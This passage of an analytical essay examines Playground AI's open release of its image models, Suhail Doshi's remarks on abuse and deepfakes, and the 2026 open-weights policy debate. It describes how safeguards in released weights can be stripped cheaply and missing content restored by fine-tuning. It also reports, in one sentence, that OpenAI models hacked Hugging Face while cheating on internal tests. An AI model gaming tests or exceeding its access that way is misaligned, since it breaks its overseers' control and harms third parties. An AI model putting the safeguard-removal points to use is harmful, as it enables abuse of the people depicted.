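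These companies funded their open releases in different ways. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can earn money when customers rent its computers to run a free model. Black Forest Labs restricts commercial use of FLUX.2 [dev] and sells access to stronger versions. This is close to what Doshi seemed to have in mind when he spoke of training something better than he gave out. The withheld version need not be much better. On a test of written text in images, *Playground v3* reports a score of 34.98 for Flux-dev, the open model from the first FLUX generation, and 35.28 for the paid Flux-pro, where higher is better.

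Playground could have tried the same arrangement by publishing a smaller v3 and selling the full one. It was less able to do so than Alibaba because pictures were its whole business. Doshi was right that a small company could advance open models for a while, but a steady supply of them depended on developers that could still make money after giving a model away.

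## The case on safety and regulation

Doshi said less about safety than about progress and research, but he did discuss it. In December 2023 a host of Latent Space asked him about app mock-ups, copyrighted material, and "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, mostly nudity and sex. Doshi didn't address the mock-ups or copyright, but he said safety was really important.

### Fakes, nudity and daily abuse

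He thought that graphics, audio and video would be involved in one of the biggest risks of the coming US election year. He imagined a relative who had never heard of ChatGPT and had just watched a video of President Biden saying something unbelievable. He said it would be very hard to explain to that person what was going on. He expected this to be troubling in 2024 and 2025.

He had also seen abuse on Playground's own site. He declined to describe the "very, very unsavory, terrible things" that the company saw every day, and said the team had recently done a big sprint on safety. He gave no counts, so the abuse could have been either rare or common. With millions of images made there every day, even one abusive image in 100,000 would mean at least twenty a day.

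Doshi found it hard to say where the limits should be. Museums are full of nudes, and a picture one person finds tasteful may offend another. Classrooms of children also used Playground, and a child could come across an unsuitable image just by scrolling.

The host pointed out that training on nudes makes a model better at drawing bodies. Doshi agreed that human anatomy was valid for a model to learn, and said he cared more about how people then used the model. He was worried about a model that could both generate nudes and keep a person's face consistent across pictures. Yet earlier in the interview he had listed consistent faces among the things he hoped researchers would work on with the v2 base models. A parent making a holiday card and somebody faking a nude of a classmate both need this ability. Playground could try to stop people from making fake nudes on its website, but it couldn't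 publish weights that worked only for harmless uses.

### Which protections survive a download

Playground removed sexual images from its training data and ran safety filters on its website. Doshi said that removing the images left less for the filters to catch.

A model trained on filtered data with few nudes is bad at drawing them, and so is every downloaded copy. This protection is only partial. Automatic filters miss some images, and a model can learn a good deal about bodies from pictures of swimmers and athletes. Anyone with a copy can also train a LoRA on the missing material. That took some engineering skill in 2023, but only one person has to do it, because others can download the result. Starting from an open base model could also save an abuser a great deal of computation, as it did for academics.

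The website's filters don't come with the weights. A hosted service can refuse a prompt, check a picture before showing it, or close the user's account, but somebody running the model at home can do without these checks, and the company can't see what that person makes. Doshi knew about the daily abuse because it happened on his site. The v2 licence forbids harassment wherever the model runs, but Playground would have to find out about it before it could enforce the licence.

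Data filtering does nothing to prevent the election fakes that worried Doshi. A fake of a politician usually shows a clothed person in a believable setting, so a model can make one without having been trained on nude images. A website can block politicians' names, but a downloaded model has no such block unless its owner adds one. However, v2 made only still pictures, so its release had little to do with the fake video in Doshi's example.

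Safeguards inside the weights don't necessarily last either. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) give the example of badLlama, a version of Meta's language model with its safeguards removed. They say a determined person can remove such safeguards for less than $200. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune some of its models, but on its own servers, where it can forbid training on child sexual abuse material. Nobel and colleagues list such material and exploitative deepfakes among the harms that open weights make easier. Their argument explains how the misuse can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

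To test Doshi's emphasis on use, a researcher would need to know how many abusive images come from downloaded models and how many from hosted ones, and how often a filter would have stopped them. Doshi offered no such figures. His position gives a good reason to police Playground's website, but it doesn't show that publishing the weights was safe.

### The harm a release adds

Defenders of open models often argue that a developer should answer only for the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. Before Playground v2 came out, people could already make fake nudes with SDXL and hobbyists' versions of Stable Diffusion.

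Doshi didn't make this argument in the Latent Space interview, but it supports the release better than his point about use does. It can hold even if nobody can police what people do with the weights, as long as those people already had something about as good.

But the same comparison applies to the benefits. If v2 was so close to SDXL that it gave abusers nothing new, it can't have given researchers and hobbyists much either. Playground said v2 was a large improvement, and with v2.5 it also worked on faces, eyes and hands, where people look for signs of a fake. The added harm was probably small, because earlier models were already good enough for much of the abuse, but Playground's own claims make it hard to argue that there was none.

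Small additions can also build up. If ten developers release models one after another, and each model increases the number of convincing fakes people can make by 5%, the total rises by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each developer could truthfully say that its own release changed little, and a regulator who looked at each release separately would miss most of the increase.

The size of the added harm is a factual question, so someone has to keep checking it. In its *Recommendations*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, says the federal government should collect and evaluate evidence about specific risks from AI models and be ready to act quickly. This would help with decisions about future releases but would do much less about weights that people had already copied.

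### Doshi on AGI and the law

Doshi has discussed regulation in public, but the published record of his views is limited. *The Pixel Revolution Part 2 with Suhail Doshi, Founder of Playground AI* (interview, 26 January 2024) covers what the rules for generative AI should be for about six minutes. It then compares the question with revenue sharing in music streaming and ends with the minimum standards that developers of AI applications should meet. The Cognitive Revolution's published outline lists these topics without his answers. The Gradient likewise lists about four minutes on "AGI discourse" in its interview of 16 May 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

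Doshi is not known to have commented on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, California's 2024 bill on the largest AI models (SB 1047), or the 2026 debate over limits on open weights.

The worries he did describe in early 2023 were about everyday life. Playground allowed each user 1,000 free images a day, and more and more people were reaching the limit. Doshi told The Cognitive Revolution that he was reluctant to raise it because he wasn't sure this level of obsession was good for people. He also imagined his son preferring AI friends to human ones, or joining a religion whose god could answer questions. He found these ideas strange and uncomfortable, though he thought such a religion might be good for humanity.

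Artists had a more immediate complaint. In October 2022 Doshi posted that AI art was art, and received insults and death threats in reply. After talking to some of the angry artists, he thought they felt threatened because software seemed to be making work they loved obsolete. He expected AI to change art as the drum machine had changed music, without ending older ways of making it. He took their fear seriously, but his answer did not settle whether developers should ask or pay artists before training on their work.

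Doshi sounded more curious than alarmed in his one recorded remark on AGI in the Latent Space interview. He described the expectation that models for text, images and sound would merge and lead to AGI, and said there were probably many more kinds of data than people had thought of. He was interested in a model of the physical world, including how fluids move.

Biden's executive order would hardly have affected Playground v2, whatever Doshi thought of it. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani called the order good news for openness on paper but warned that much depended on the details. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), repeats their point that its reporting requirements began at 10²⁶ training operations, well above any open project at the time. Playground's 256 H100s came online only about two months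 before v2 appeared. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Running all 256 at full speed for two months would come to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one seventy-fifth of the threshold.

### The policy debate in 2026

By 2026 the argument over open weights was mostly about language models that could write code and find security flaws. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free, downloadable model that rivalled the best American ones. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Fortune).

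The industry replied with an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI. The letter argued that open models help competition and security, and asked the government to address real risks through targeted measures.

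Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban on open models, which he called protectionist and ineffective. But he wanted stronger safety tests for all models, open and closed, and he disputed the letter's claim about security. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Forlini was sceptical of the companies' motives. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and Replit, another signatory, builds its product on models from other companies. When Playground started with Stable Diffusion, it was in much the same position as Replit. Financial interests like these don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that the number of signatories isn't strong evidence for it.

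Other proposals stop short of a ban. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced that summer, would turn state rules on safety plans and incident reports into federal law, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights, which would legally protect developers who meet certain conditions. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of their weights when they publish them.

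Laws also often assume that one company controls a product from start to finish. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes how open source developers in California pointed out this mistake in several proposals and persuaded lawmakers to change them while keeping their safety aims. For example, a rule requiring a developer to monitor every user makes sense for Playground's website, but Playground couldn't follow it for a copy of v2 on somebody's laptop.

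### Why image models don't settle the question

The case for releasing v2 depended partly on how the harm from image abuse adds up. One fake nude can do terrible harm to the person it shows, but the total harm grows roughly with the number of fakes people make and share, so police and websites can prevent some later abuse by acting against one offender. But if a model helped people make a biological weapon, a single success could be a catastrophe.

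This makes the number of people with access much more important. Suppose ten malicious people can use a dangerous model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 1%. If a release gives the model to 1,000 such people, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are invented, but they show why a society might tolerate wide access to one kind of model and not another.

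The added-harm argument may also lead to a different conclusion for hacking. People could already make fakes with SDXL when v2 appeared, but no earlier open model provides a baseline for the first one with a new hacking ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written soon after the July letter, says the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

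Regulating use is not enough either. Mowshowitz argues that once a model is open, people will do anything it can be modified to do, legal or not. He adds that policing use would require checking every command given to every general model, which would be far more intrusive than overseeing the few companies that train the largest ones. His argument goes too far when applied to images, since the law can at least punish people who share fake nudes. But punishment after a biological attack would come too late for the victims and might not deter the attacker.

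The best reply from defenders of open weights concerns cybersecurity. antirez, the pen name of the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, argues that restricting access hinders the people who fix software flaws more than those who exploit them. Volunteers who maintain open source software miss flaws that a stronger model would help them find, unless a company admits them to a special programme. Determined attackers can get access to the strongest models or retrain open ones. With a good model of their own, maintainers can find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

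Closed models aren't safe by default either. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the company's internal tests, which didn't require anyone to download weights. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argue that open models let more engineers correct unwanted behaviour, but they accept that the security risks of the most capable open models deserve monitoring.

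This is a serious argument for giving defenders access, but giving them access doesn't always require publishing the weights. A company could let far more maintainers use a hosted model while still watching for attacks, though the maintainers would depend on that company's approval, which is what Sanfilippo objects to. Fixes also take time to reach people's computers, and attackers can use that time. The argument is weaker still for biology, because a vaccine takes longer to distribute than a software update.

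Sanfilippo calls for an international safety organisation that governments recognise, rather than leaving each developer to decide alone whether a model is safe enough. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a model's openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. For v2, such an assessment would mainly have covered sexual and political fakes. It would also have to cover hacking for Kimi K3, and the result could reasonably be different.
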